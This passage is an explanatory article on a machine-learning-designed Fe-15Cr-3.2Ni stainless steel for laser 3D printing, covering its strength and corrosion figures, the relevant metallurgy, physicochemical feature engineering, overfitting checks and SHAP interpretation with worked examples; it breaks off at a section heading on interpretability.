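# The AI-designed, corrosion-resistant steel for 3D printing from the University of South China and Purdue University

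## What was reported, and the metallurgy needed to follow it

Steel is iron with a little carbon and, usually, several other elements that change its properties. Metallurgists have mostly chosen those elements and their amounts through experience and repeated trials. In a study published on 31 March 2026 in the *International Journal of Extreme Manufacturing*, researchers used machine learning, software that finds patterns in past measurements, to choose the recipe of a steel for 3D printing. By weight the steel is 15% chromium, 3.2% nickel, 0.8% manganese, 0.6% copper, 0.56% silicon, 0.4% aluminium and 0.16% carbon, and the remaining 79% or so is iron. Metallurgists write such a recipe as chemical symbols and percentages, which for this steel begin Fe-15Cr-3.2Ni. The researchers printed the metal with a laser and then held it at 480 °C for six hours, its only heat treatment. According to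 Nanowerk's *Machine learning designs cheaper and rust-proof steel for 3D printing* (2026), which carries the journal's press release, the finished steel withstood stresses of 1,713 megapascals (MPa), stretched by 15.5% before breaking, and corroded in salt water at a rate of 0.105 millimetres a year.

The paper's title begins *Interpretable machine learning integrated with physicochemical feature*. Yating Luo is the first of its seven authors and Hongmei Zhu the last, and the other five are Tao Zhu, Cunliang Pan, Xu Ben, Xudong An and Xiaoming Wang. The lead institution is the University of South China, a public university in Hengyang, Hunan Province. Some reports call it "South China University", which can be confused with the South China University of Technology, a separate institution in Guangzhou. Wang is the only author at Purdue University in the United States, according to the trade-press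 article *Most 3D Printing Metals Are Adapted. This One Was Designed with AI*. The National Natural Science Foundation of China supported the work. Hongmei Zhu had already published on laser-printed stainless steels from the university's laser manufacturing laboratory.

### Strength and ductility

The mechanical figures all come from one kind of test, in which a machine grips a bar at both ends and pulls until it snaps, while recording the force and how much the bar lengthens. The force divided by the bar's original cross-sectional area is the stress, measured in megapascals (one megapascal is one newton per square millimetre). The lengthening divided by the original length is the strain. Plotting stress against strain gives the stress-strain curve.

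When a testing machine pulls a bar of the new steel with a cross-section of 100 square millimetres and a measured length of 100 millimetres, the curve begins as a steep straight line. In this region the bar stretches in proportion to the load and springs back to its old length when the machine releases it. Steel is so stiff that at 1,500 MPa this temporary stretch is only about three-quarters of a millimetre. Around that point the line starts to bend because some of the stretch is now permanent. The stress at which a metal begins to deform permanently is its *yield strength*. The bend is gradual in many steels, so engineers usually use the stress that leaves 0.2% permanent stretch. *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel*, an article for investors, repeats the paper's figure of 1,502 MPa for the new steel.

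Past the yield point, the curve climbs much more slowly to a peak. The height of the peak is the *tensile strength*, the highest pulling stress a metal bears before it breaks. For this bar, it corresponds to a load of about 171,000 newtons, or the weight of about 17 tonnes. After the peak, the bar narrows at one spot, the neck, and the load falls until the bar breaks there. Fitted back together, the two pieces would measure about 115.5 millimetres. That permanent lengthening, 15.5% of the original length, is the *elongation*, the usual measure of *ductility*, or how far a metal stretches before breaking. News reports often call this flexibility, which is misleading because a ductile bar stays stretched instead of springing back as a flexible ruler does.

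Engineers want both strength and ductility because a strong part with little ductility can fail without warning, but the two are hard to combine. Metals stretch permanently because their crystals contain dislocations, which are line-shaped faults in the stacking of the atoms. Under enough stress, a dislocation glides through the crystal and shifts one part past another by about one atomic spacing. Anything that blocks this motion raises the yield strength, but the same motion lets the metal stretch. Where dislocations can hardly move, the metal at the tip of a flaw cannot yield to relieve the high stress there, and the flaw grows into a crack.

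There is a second reason, which follows from how a neck forms. Let σ and ε stand for the stress and strain worked out from the bar's actual dimensions at each moment, and A for its actual cross-section. The load is

F = σA.

Stretching barely changes the volume of the metal, so a small extra strain dε shrinks A by the same fraction, and the load that the bar can carry changes by

dF/F = dσ/σ − dε.

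Stretching hardens the metal, which raises σ, but it also thins the bar. As long as the hardening rate dσ/dε is larger than σ, the hardening outweighs the thinning. A spot that stretches slightly ahead of the rest can then carry more load than before, so the stretching moves elsewhere and the bar thins evenly. Once dσ/dε drops to σ, the thinnest spot keeps thinning and becomes the neck. The French engineer Armand Considère worked out this condition in the nineteenth century. A treatment that raises σ without also raising the hardening rate therefore makes necking start earlier in the stretch. A steel can partly avoid this if something inside it keeps hardening the metal late in the stretch.

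### Martensite, austenite and what tempering does

Iron atoms can stack in more than one pattern. At around 1,000 °C, the atoms in steel form *austenite*, a comparatively soft crystal that can hold a fair amount of dissolved carbon. When plain steel cools slowly, the atoms rearrange into a pattern that can hold almost no carbon, and the carbon separates out as carbides, which are hard compounds of carbon and metal. When the steel cools fast, the carbon has no time to separate, and the crystal shears abruptly into *martensite*, a hard, distorted form packed with trapped carbon and dislocations. Knives, springs and tools get much of their strength from martensite.

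Laser printing cools metal fast enough to make martensite without a separate quench. In *Microstructure and Mechanical Properties of Laser Direct Energy Deposited Martensitic Stainless Steel*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2024) found very fine, hard martensite in a common stainless grade, 410, in its *as-printed* state, meaning after printing and before any heat treatment. They then gave the metal a conventional heat treatment, heating it at 980 °C for three hours to turn it back into austenite, then reheating samples for five hours at 250, 600 or 750 °C.

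The second of those steps is *tempering*, reheating a hardened steel to a moderate temperature to change its internal structure. Fresh martensite tends to be brittle. Tempering lets some of the trapped carbon move and relieves part of the distortion, which usually lowers strength and restores ductility. In a suitable recipe it can also add strength, because atoms of other elements start to move and collect into *precipitates*, small particles of a different composition that form inside the solid metal. A gliding dislocation needs extra stress to cut through a precipitate or bow around it. Many tiny, closely spaced particles strengthen the steel more than a few large ones. With too much heat or time, the large particles grow as the small ones dissolve, and the strength drops again. The useful precipitates in the new steel include particles of copper and particles of nickel with aluminium.

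Some austenite can survive cooling to room temperature, particularly where nickel or carbon makes it more stable. This austenite is soft, but pulling the steel can turn it into martensite. The change happens where the metal is straining most, so it hardens the places where a neck would otherwise begin and provides the late hardening that Considère's condition requires. The effect is also known in steels that are not printed. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving 2.6 GPa tensile strength with outstanding ductility*, kept about 15% austenite by volume in a quenched and tempered steel and credited it with improving the ductility.

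Chromium makes steel stainless. Ordinary steel rusts because its oxide is loose and porous, so water and oxygen keep reaching fresh iron. With at least about 11% chromium dissolved in the metal, a chromium-rich oxide forms instead, in a film a few millionths of a millimetre thick that clings to the surface and seals it. If something scratches the film, chromium in the metal beneath reacts with oxygen and repairs it, though salt water can still break the film down in places. Chromium bound up in carbides does not help maintain the film, so a steel with 15% chromium overall can still have patches with less than the required 11% dissolved in the metal.

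### Printing steel with a laser

In *laser-directed energy deposition* (LDED), a laser melts metal as it is fed onto the part, commonly as a stream of powder from a nozzle that moves with the beam. Other directed energy deposition machines use an electron beam or a plasma arc instead, as *High-Temperature Properties of LP-DED Additive Manufactured Ferritic STS 430 Deposits* explains. In *laser powder bed fusion* (LPBF), the machine spreads a thin layer of powder over the whole work area, the laser melts a pattern into it, and the process repeats for the next layer. LPBF can make finer detail because it uses a smaller laser spot and thinner layers. LDED suits large parts, and workshops also use it to rebuild worn ones.

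The new steel was printed using LDED. The press release describes this method, and its photograph shows an LDED system at work, but *Most 3D Printing Metals Are Adapted* gives the method as LPBF, and the investor article names both in different paragraphs. The two methods heat and cool metal at very different rates, so results from one may not hold for the other.

Either way, the process is very different from casting or forging. A large casting may take hours to cool, and a forging press squeezes pores shut and breaks up coarse crystals. In printing, a laser melts a pool of metal perhaps a millimetre across, which freezes within moments. The metal shrinks as it freezes, but the cold metal underneath holds it in place, which puts the new metal in tension. Any films of liquid still between the crystals can then tear open. Gas that has no time to escape leaves pores. The laser reheats the existing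 metal with each new track and layer, so metal near the bottom of a part has usually gone through more heating cycles than metal near the top, and may differ from it in structure and strength.

An alloy developed for casting won't necessarily tolerate any of this. Stevenson (2026), in *Knowledge Guided AI Designs Stronger, More Printable Metal Alloys*, points out that an alloy can look excellent in theory and still crack or turn out porous. Operators may also find that only a narrow range of machine settings gives sound metal. Later processing usually doesn't solve these problems, because printed parts are close to their final shape and manufacturers do not roll or forge them afterwards. *Additive manufacturing metallurgy guided machine learning design* concludes that composition and thermal history therefore largely determine how the part performs.

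Old alloys can print well. *Most 3D Printing Metals Are Adapted* lists three that date back decades and are now staples of the printing industry: the stainless steel 316L, the titanium alloy Ti-6Al-4V and the nickel alloy Inconel 718. They also weld fairly well, which is a similar test. Rapid cooling strengthens the metal by producing fine crystals and many dislocations. Very strong steels are harder to print because hard martensite stretches little when the shrinking metal pulls on it.

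### The problem the study set out to solve

Luo and colleagues wanted a printed steel that is both very strong and ductile. The traditional threshold for an ultrahigh-strength steel is a yield strength of about 1,380 MPa, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Evaluation of Additively Manufactured Ultrahard Steels* (2024), and the new steel exceeds it by about 120 MPa. According to the press release, printed steels that already combine strength and ductility depend on expensive elements (cobalt, molybdenum or a lot of nickel), need several rounds of heat treatment after printing, and often corrode badly in harsh environments.

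Not every strong steel has all of these problems. The laboratory's examples of ultrahigh-strength steels, grades 4130, 4140 and 4340, contain little or no nickel and are fairly cheap. But they often need a series of tempering, annealing or stress-relieving treatments to perform at their best, and with only about 1% chromium they rust. AerMet100, an aircraft steel, gets its combination of strength and toughness from roughly 13% cobalt and 11% nickel, and it is not stainless either. Hydrogen from its surroundings can also enter the metal and make it brittle. *Influence of isothermal tempering on microstructures and hydrogen-environmentally embrittlement susceptibility* examines this embrittlement in laser-printed AerMet100, a concern for heavily loaded aircraft parts in sea air.

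The complaint about corrosion applies less widely than the other two. Maraging stainless steels, in which precipitates harden a very low-carbon martensite, are already used in aircraft and pressure vessels, and *Achieving High-Performance Laser-Directed Energy Deposited Fe–Cr–Ni–Co–Mo...* gives good corrosion resistance as one of the reasons. The steel in that paper was also printed by LDED, but it contains nickel, cobalt and molybdenum. Strong printed steels that resist rust therefore already existed, and the open question was whether one could be made without the costly elements and the long heat treatment.

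Other groups have worked on parts of the same problem. *Sustainable, ultra-strong and ductile steel through advanced processing* (2023), a press release from the Max Planck institute for iron research in Düsseldorf, presented steels with a moderate amount of manganese and few other additions, and listed cost and sustainability as aims alongside strength and ductility. For printed steel, one option is to keep the recipe and adjust the printer's settings. According to the investor article, researchers from the US Air Force and Texas A&M University did this in 2020, using a model of laser heating to find settings that reduced flaws, and reached tensile strengths of up to 1,400 MPa.

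Luo and colleagues worked on the steel's composition and heat treatment instead. Their steel has no cobalt or molybdenum and only 3.2% nickel, compared with about 18% in the maraging steel that printing firms use most. They had to choose the amounts of seven elements besides iron, as well as a tempering temperature and time, which left far too many combinations to melt and test one by one. To narrow them down, they represented each candidate steel in their software by 81 physical and chemical features of its elements.

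## How a steel's recipe was turned into features that predict its properties

Luo and colleagues started from a dataset of high-strength steels. In a dataset like this, each row is one steel in one condition, and the columns hold its composition, treatment and tensile test results. A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which software tunes until the formula can take a steel's composition and treatment and produce a value close to the measured result. Researchers can then enter a recipe that nobody has made and get a predicted strength.

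A workflow diagram in Manufactur3D's *University of South China Develops AI-Designed Steel for 3D Printing* (2026) shows that the team next screened the physicochemical features in three steps, then built separate models for tensile strength, yield strength and elongation. Separate models make sense because a feature that matters a lot for strength may have little to do with ductility.

The treatment columns matter as well as the recipe. Tempering made the new steel about 30% stronger without changing its composition, so a model that used only the recipe would predict the same properties before and after tempering. *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel* reports that the team later optimised the heat treatment together with the element contents, which implies that the models use the treatment as an input.

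These datasets are small because each row requires someone to melt an alloy, heat-treat it and break a test bar. The Matbench steels task, a standard benchmark for steel models, has 312 compositions with their yield strengths, according to *Statistical Embeddings for Similarity, Retrieval, and Interpretable Alignment of Numeric Tabular Datasets* (2026). Some groups pad their data. *Accelerating the Design of Resorbable Magnesium Alloys* (2026) expanded 312 samples to 600 using the mean and spread of the measured properties, which yielded 410 unique points. Such padding can make a model's output smoother, but it adds no new experimental results.

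Press accounts of the new steel don't give the size of the dataset or the models' errors. Two other 2026 studies applied a similar procedure to other metals and documented each step. *Knowledge-enabled data-driven smart design of ultra-strong ductile near-α titanium alloys* (2026) used 175 measurements of strength and 312 of ductility, all from high-speed impact tests. *Deciphering the strength-ductility trade-off in (CuNiMn)-X alloys via interpretable machine learning* (2026) used 1,340 entries on the compressive strength and ductility of cast alloys, mostly of copper, nickel, manganese and a few other metals.

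### Models that use only composition and treatment

The simplest approach is to give the model the percentage of each element and a description of the processing. Sinha and Das (2024) did this in *From Data to Design*, using about 300 data points from the literature. Their inputs were the amounts of seven elements (including iron) and how far cold rolling had deformed the steel. They compared several types of model and preferred a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the nickel content is above 5%.

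They set aside 20% of the data for testing and scored the predictions with R², which compares a model's errors with those of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)².

A perfect model scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The random forest scored 0.99 for tensile strength, 0.94 for elongation and 0.85 for yield strength. Its typical error was about 21 MPa for tensile strength and 81 MPa for yield strength. Plain percentages can therefore work well as features, at least for steels similar to those in the dataset, and steelmakers often need predictions for such steels. *Multitask-Informed Prior for In-Context Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) also predicts steel properties from composition and process parameters, partly for quality control.

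Designing a new steel is harder because the interesting recipes may be unlike anything in the table. If only five steels in a dataset contain copper, a model has to learn copper's effect from those five and separate it from the effects of whatever else was unusual about them. According to the investor article, which paraphrases the paper here, models built directly on composition and processing need a high-quality dataset. Adding intermediate variables between the recipe and the properties eases that requirement.

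### What atomic radius and the speed of sound add

The intermediate variables that Luo and colleagues chose were the physicochemical features. The examples that Manufactur3D gives are atomic radius, electron behaviour and acoustic velocity, which is the speed of sound in the element. Each has some connection with how a metal deforms:

- An atom that is larger or smaller than its neighbours distorts the crystal around it, and a gliding dislocation needs extra stress to get past the distortion.
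- The number of outer electrons, and how strongly an atom attracts them, influence how firmly atoms bond and which crystal structure they prefer.
- Sound travels fast through a solid with light atoms and stiff bonds. In a thin rod its speed is √(E/ρ), where E is the stiffness and ρ the density. Stiffness also affects how much stress a dislocation needs in order to move.

All of these features are calculated from the percentages, so they add outside knowledge about the elements but no information about a particular steel beyond its recipe. For example, nickel and copper are neighbours in the periodic table and have atoms of nearly the same size, but a table of percentages doesn't show this. When the table lists radii and electron counts instead, a measurement on a nickel steel also provides some evidence about copper steels.

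Atomic size can be misleading. Nickel dissolves readily in iron, whereas copper hardly dissolves in it at moderate temperatures and tends to separate into particles. A model that relied on size alone would miss this difference, which is one reason to start with dozens of features instead of two or three.

*What Information is Necessary and Sufficient to Predict Materials Properties* (2022) describes two ways to handle the complicated relation between composition and properties. Researchers can build the complexity into the features or leave the model to learn it during training. The second approach makes fewer assumptions but needs more training data. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) finds features built from expert knowledge particularly effective when data are limited. *Agentic Design of Compositional Descriptors via Autoresearch for Materials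 Science Applications* (2026) concludes that with small experimental datasets, the quality of the features can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

Some of the experimental support for this comes from a different problem. *Data-efficient machine-learning of complex Fe-Mo intermetallics using domain knowledge* (2025) predicted the formation energies of iron-molybdenum crystals, meaning the energy change when each crystal forms from the pure elements. Features describing the chemistry and arrangement of the atoms around each site reduced the error to 0.025 electronvolts per atom with a very small training set. All three types of model tested improved by a similar amount. But formation energy is a property of a perfect crystal, while a steel's strength depends heavily on dislocations, precipitates and flaws, which averages over the elements don't describe directly.

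### A worked example on the published recipe

Features of this kind usually start from atomic per cent, the share of atoms that belong to each element, because bonding and distortion depend on how many atoms there are and not on how much they weigh. To convert, one divides each weight percentage w by the element's atomic mass M and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

cᵢ = (wᵢ/Mᵢ) / Σ(wⱼ/Mⱼ).

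A hundred grams of the new steel contains 0.16 grams of carbon, or 0.16/12.01 = 0.0133 moles, out of 1.835 moles of atoms. Because carbon atoms are so light, carbon makes up 0.16% of the steel's weight but 0.73% of its atoms, while copper makes up 0.6% of the weight and 0.51% of the atoms.

| Element | Weight % | Atomic % | Atomic radius (picometres) | Valence electrons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
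| Iron | 79.28 | 77.38 | 124 | 8 |
| Chromium | 15.00 | 15.72 | 125 | 6 |
| Nickel | 3.20 | 2.97 | 125 | 10 |
| Silicon | 0.56 | 1.09 | 115 | 4 |
| Aluminium | 0.40 | 0.81 | 143 | 3 |
| Manganese | 0.80 | 0.79 | 135 | 7 |
| Carbon | 0.16 | 0.73 | 77 | 4 |
| Copper | 0.60 | 0.51 | 128 | 11 |

The simplest feature is a composition-weighted mean. For any property f of the elements,

f̄ = Σ cᵢfᵢ.

The radii in the table give the steel a mean atomic radius of 124.0 picometres (trillionths of a metre). The same formula applied to the last column gives an average of 7.64 valence electrons per atom.

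A mean says nothing about variety. An alloy of equal numbers of large and small atoms could have the same mean radius as a pure metal, yet its crystal would be far more distorted. A common measure of size mismatch, which both the titanium study and the copper-alloy study use, is

δ = √[Σ cᵢ(1 − rᵢ/r̄)²],

where rᵢ is the radius of each element and r̄ the mean radius. For the new steel δ is about 3.7%.

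Carbon accounts for about three-quarters of the sum under the square root, although fewer than one atom in a hundred is carbon. Chromium, by far the most plentiful addition, contributes less than 1% because its atoms are almost the same size as iron's. Doubling the carbon to 0.32% by weight would raise δ to about 4.9%, and leaving carbon out would lower it to 1.8%. The ranking fits what metallurgists have long known, that carbon strongly hardens martensite. But the number itself needs some care, because the formula assumes that all the atoms share the same kind of site in the crystal, while carbon atoms sit in the gaps between iron atoms and distort the crystal differently.

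These are typical formulas for such features, and the list of 81 may include others. The copper-alloy study applied three formulas to 25 properties of the elements: the weighted mean, the weighted standard deviation, and the δ formula with other properties in place of the radius. That gives 75 features, and the other four of its 79 appear to be the entropy of mixing, the enthalpy of mixing and two related quantities.

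### Metallurgical equations and computed phase diagrams

Element properties are one source of intermediate variables. Another is metallurgical theory, in the form of equations for quantities that researchers already know to be important. For example, a widely used linear formula from the 1960s estimates the temperature at which martensite begins to form on cooling:

T = 539 − 423C − 30.4Mn − 17.7Ni − 12.1Cr − 7.5Mo,

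with T in °C and each symbol standing for the weight percentage of that element. The new steel comes out at about 209 °C. This would be a useful input, as it indicates how much austenite might survive cooling. But the formula comes from steels with no more than about 5% chromium, and here the chromium term alone subtracts 181 °C. Equations fitted to familiar steels can become unreliable when the recipe is unusual.

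A third source of features is CALPHAD, short for "calculation of phase diagrams". CALPHAD software stores fitted equations for the energy of each possible crystal phase and finds the mixture of phases with the lowest total energy at a given composition and temperature. The output might be the fraction of austenite at 1,000 °C or the temperature at which a certain carbide dissolves.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Additive manufacturing metallurgy guided machine learning design of versatile alloys*, ran large numbers of thermodynamic simulations and trained fast models to approximate the results. Their models predicted how wide a temperature range the alloy freezes over, how prone it is to cracking as it solidifies, and how quickly carbides form. These properties determine whether an alloy will print well. Luo and colleagues' models instead predict tensile strength and elongation, which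 reveal printing problems only indirectly, for instance when a cracked bar breaks early.

Simulation can also supply the whole dataset. *Physics-Based Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Structure-Property Relationships* (2025) used a commercial program called JMatPro to generate 4,900 cases of low-alloy steel, with the tensile strength, yield strength and hardness of each. That is about sixteen times as many rows as the Matbench steels task has. The models were trained to reproduce JMatPro's results, so any error in its calculations carries over into their predictions. The dataset also lacks elongation, which Luo and colleagues needed as much as strength.

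Basic CALPHAD also assumes equilibrium, meaning that atoms have had time to settle into the most stable arrangement. Laser-printed metal cools too fast for that, and martensite does not appear on an equilibrium phase diagram. Extensions of the method handle some of these effects but need more data and assumptions.

According to the investor article, Luo and colleagues chose physicochemical features because they judged that the many interacting elements in ultra-strong, ductile steels make both metallurgical equations and CALPHAD difficult to use. This reasoning is plausible, but it rests on convenience. Features such as mean radius are easy to compute for any recipe, but they are less closely connected to what happens inside the steel. A fair test would train all three kinds of model on the same steels and compare their errors.

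### Cutting down the list of features

According to the review *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Materials Science* (2020), a feature should be much easier to obtain than the property it helps predict. It should also capture something that controls the property and add little unnecessary information. A list of 81 features is bound to include some that overlap. For example, atomic radius, covalent radius and van der Waals radius all measure the size of an atom in slightly different ways.

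Correlation filtering removes much of this repetition. The usual measure is the Pearson coefficient,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x and y are the values of two features for each alloy and the bars mark their averages. If the two rise together along a straight line, r is 1. If one falls steadily as the other rises, it is −1, and with no linear relation it is about 0. When two features in the copper-alloy study had an r beyond 0.90 in either direction, the researchers kept the one more closely correlated with the property they wanted to predict. This reduced the 79 features to 24 for strength and 27 for fracture strain (the ductility measure in a compression test).

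Pearson's coefficient, r, can be close to zero for a very informative feature if the relation is curved, for example if strength rises with the feature and then falls again. The titanium study also calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another, whatever the shape of the relation. When two features had a correlation above 0.8, the study dropped the one with less mutual information. For strength, 11 of the 27 candidate features remained.

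The next step ranks the remaining features by importance. Each question in a random forest's decision trees divides the alloys into two groups, and a good question makes the property values within each group more alike. A feature's importance score is the sum of the improvements from the questions that use it. For titanium, five features accounted for more than 90% of the total, and the researchers dropped the other six. The copper-alloy team removed the least important feature, retrained the forest and repeated the process. The error fell as they removed useless features, then rose when they began removing useful ones. It was lowest with 10 features for strength and 12 for fracture strain.

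A subset search then checks which features work best in combination, since two that score well alone may add little to each other. The number of possible subsets of n features is 2ⁿ − 1. For 81 features this is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, far too many to try, but for the five remaining titanium features it is only 31. The titanium study tested all 31 and settled on three features for strength:

- the strain rate, or how fast the test deformed the metal
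- the Fermi energy, roughly the highest energy that electrons in the metal occupy at absolute zero
- a quantity called Ω, which compares the tendency of the elements to mix at random with the heat that they release or absorb on mixing.

For titanium's strength, no element percentages reached the final stage, and the study concludes that physical features predict better than percentages do. The ductility results are less clear, because the contents of vanadium, iron and zirconium all reached the final stage. A model using vanadium content, strain rate and enthalpy of mixing had an R² of 0.83 on test alloys, and replacing vanadium content with a ratio of two stiffnesses gave 0.82. The researchers preferred the second model as a balance between accuracy and ease of interpretation. Most of the predictive power in both models came from strain rate, which is a test condition rather than a property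 of the alloy. Without strain rate, no combination of three features scored above 0.21.

### Overfitting and how researchers test for it

Screening matters because a model with too many inputs can fit almost anything. With 81 steels and 81 unrelated features, even a weighted sum of the features can reproduce every measured strength exactly, and it could still do so if the strengths were shuffled among the steels at random. This problem is called overfitting. The model fits the measurement errors along with any real patterns, so its predictions for a new steel can't be trusted.

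The standard safeguard is to hide some of the alloys from the model during training and test it on them afterwards. In Sinha and Das's work, the random forest's score on its training data was misleadingly high. It stayed close to 1, while its score on hidden data started lower and rose to about 0.85 as they added more steels.

Test results from small datasets are uncertain. The titanium study held back 20% of its alloys for testing, or about 35 measurements for strength, and split the data only once. The chosen model had a typical error of 52 MPa on the training alloys and 99 MPa on the test alloys, a normal sign of some overfitting. But several other feature sets did better on the test alloys than on the training alloys. One scored 0.88 on the test alloys and 0.78 on the training alloys. The study calls this overfitting too, but overfitting produces the opposite pattern. The test measurements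 probably just happened to be easy to predict.

The copper-alloy study dealt with this by repeating the split 100 times. Its headline accuracy for strength, 89.2%, comes from the best split, so the researchers also reported the model's average performance to show that they had not relied on a "lucky split". The average R² was 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A random forest given the same features averaged 0.72 and varied more than twice as much from split to split. Even the average may be slightly too high, because the team used the test alloys to choose the model's settings and seems to have selected the features before making the splits. Either step can unintentionally leak information about the test alloys into the model.

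Near-duplicate rows can also leak information from the training set into the test set. Published papers often report the same steel after several treatments, and a random split will put some of these rows in each set. The model then only has to interpolate between known results. A team that wants to invent a steel learns more by hiding all the rows for a given steel, or all the rows from a given paper, together and measuring how far the score drops.

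### Other printing methods and other metals

Manufactur3D reports that the models' data are specific to LDED and may not suit other printing methods, and that applying the method to an entirely new class of material would require screening the features again.

The first limit is that mean radius and size mismatch depend only on the recipe, so they have the same values whether a workshop casts the steel or prints it. Unless the dataset also describes the printing, the model will predict the same properties for both. One alloy that Su and colleagues designed had a yield strength anywhere from 1,062 to 1,769 MPa depending on how they printed it, even though they used LDED every time. Restricting a dataset to LDED therefore removes variation between methods but leaves variation between machines and settings.

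Adding thermal conditions as inputs helps only if someone has recorded them. The JMatPro study included cooling rate, but it used only three values, for cooling in a furnace, in air and in iced brine. The study acknowledges that these do not reproduce the layer-by-layer cooling of a printed part. Stevenson reports that a group led by Northeastern University in China has gone further by building a model that designs the alloy and its printing settings together.

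The valence electron average from the worked example shows why new screening was needed. It was the most important feature for predicting crystal structure in the copper-alloy study. Under the rule used there, alloys with an average above 8 have the face-centred cubic structure, as austenite does. Those below 6.87 have the body-centred cubic structure, of which martensite is a slightly stretched version, and those in between contain both. At 7.64, the new steel should be a mixture, and it does contain both martensite and some austenite. But pure iron, with an average of exactly 8, is at the edge of the face-centred range and yet is body-centred at room temperature. Because the rule fails for iron, it is a poor guide to steel, even though it happens to give the right answer here.

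The features that survive screening also differ from one metal to the next. Of the three features kept for predicting the strength of titanium alloys, only Ω is among the ten kept for the copper alloys, though the two teams started from different candidate features and tested their metals at very different speeds. *Agentic Design of Compositional Descriptors via Autoresearch for Materials Science Applications* warns that even within a single class of material, features tuned to one property or dataset may not work well on another.

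## How the model was interpreted and a recipe chosen

According to *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel*, Luo and colleagues first worked out how each element affected the models' predictions. They then picked elements that could improve both strength and ductility, and searched for the best combination of heat treatment and amounts of those elements.

The researchers used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) to see how the elements affected the model's predictions. SHAP splits a single prediction among the model's inputs, and each input's share is its *SHAP value*. They searched for a recipe with NSGA-III, a genetic algorithm for problems with several goals.

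### Splitting a prediction among its inputs

SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who earn something together might divide the proceeds. In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in which members join the group one at a time and each receives the amount they add to its earnings. That amount depends on who has already joined (a pilot adds little to a company without an aeroplane), so Shapley averaged it over every possible order of joining. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

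Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated a model's inputs as the players and its prediction as the earnings. Let v(S) be the average prediction when only the inputs in the set S have known values. The SHAP value of input i is then

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when i joins the set. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

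An invented model with two inputs shows how this works. It predicts tensile strength from whether a steel contains 1% copper and whether it has had a tempering treatment. The dataset contains equal numbers of all four kinds of steel, and the model's predictions, in MPa, are:

| | Untempered | Tempered |
|---|---:|---:|
| No copper | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| 1% copper | 1,240 | 1,500 |

The model predicts 1,500 MPa for the tempered steel with copper. If neither input is known, the best estimate is the average of all four predictions, 1,310. It becomes 1,370, the average of the bottom row, if only the copper content is known, and 1,400, the average of the right-hand column, if only the tempering is known.

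There are two possible orders. If copper comes first, it adds 60 MPa (from 1,310 to 1,370) and tempering adds the remaining 130. If tempering comes first, it adds 90 and copper adds 100. Averaging the two orders gives copper a SHAP value of 80 and tempering a value of 110, and the contributions add up to the prediction:

1,310 + 80 + 110 = 1,500.

For the untempered steel with copper, the same procedure gives SHAP values of 40 for copper and −110 for tempering, so the model's prediction is 1,310 + 40 − 110 = 1,240. Both steels contain the same amount of copper, but its SHAP value is twice as large in the tempered one because the model's predictions rise more with copper after tempering. An element can also have a SHAP value in a steel that doesn't contain it. The tempered steel without copper gets −80 for copper because it is compared with an average that includes steels with copper.

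To get one figure for each input across a whole dataset, researchers usually average its SHAP values, ignoring their signs. Here that gives 60 for copper and 90 for tempering. These averages show how much the predictions depend on an input, but not whether more of it is better. To see that, researchers have to plot the SHAP values against the amount of the input.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of splitting a prediction into a sum of shares meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, an absent input's share must be zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. The shares still depend on the definition of v(S), which matters a great deal when inputs are related.

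The calculation also slows down as inputs are added, because each additional input doubles the number of possible sets. Ten inputs have 1,024. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) classes the exact calculation as NP-hard in general, meaning no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. For models made of decision trees, a shortcut gives exact values quickly. For other models, software usually estimates the values from a sample of sets.

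### From features to elements

A workflow diagram reproduced by Manufactur3D lists copper, aluminium, nickel and chromium among the key candidate elements from the SHAP analysis. Press accounts don't give the size or direction of each element's effect, or the range of concentrations over which it holds. The selection makes metallurgical sense, since copper, nickel and aluminium form strengthening precipitates and chromium makes steel stainless.

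Models built on physicochemical features need an extra step here, because SHAP gives credit to features such as mean atomic radius, and nobody can add radius to a melt. One has to work out how each element changes the features. If one atomic per cent of an element replaces a little of everything else in the steel, a weighted mean f̄ changes by

Δf̄ = 0.01 × (fᵢ − f̄),

where fᵢ is the element's own value. The new steel averages 7.64 valence electrons per atom. Copper has 11, so adding one atomic per cent raises the average by 0.034, and nickel raises it by 0.024. Chromium lowers it by 0.016 and aluminium by 0.046. If a model favoured a higher electron count and nothing else, it would recommend copper and nickel and count against the other two. The four elements probably emerged from several features together, or from the separate models for strength and elongation.

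Another way to get from features to elements is to vary the recipe and see how the prediction changes. Mahata and Beaver (2026), in *Ductility Design Rules for Tungsten based Refractory High Entropy Alloys*, did this for alloys that might line fusion reactors. They trained a model to tell ductile alloys from brittle ones, using only 87 alloys, of which 40 were ductile at room temperature and 47 brittle. SHAP ranked electronic features highly, including the valence electron average. The researchers then generated new compositions within the range of their data and mapped the model's predictions. The model predicted that moderate additions of titanium, nickel and cobalt would make ductility more likely, and that a lot of chromium would make brittleness more likely.

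Chromium was therefore a drawback in tungsten alloys but a key candidate in the new steel. An element's effect depends on the metal around it, so a SHAP result applies only to the kind of alloy in the dataset. Composition may not be the most important input. *Target driven design of high strength yet corrosion resistant* reports that, in a medium-manganese steel, the key factor SHAP identified for both mechanical and corrosion properties was the temperature at which the researchers turned the steel to austenite.

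### What "interpretable" means

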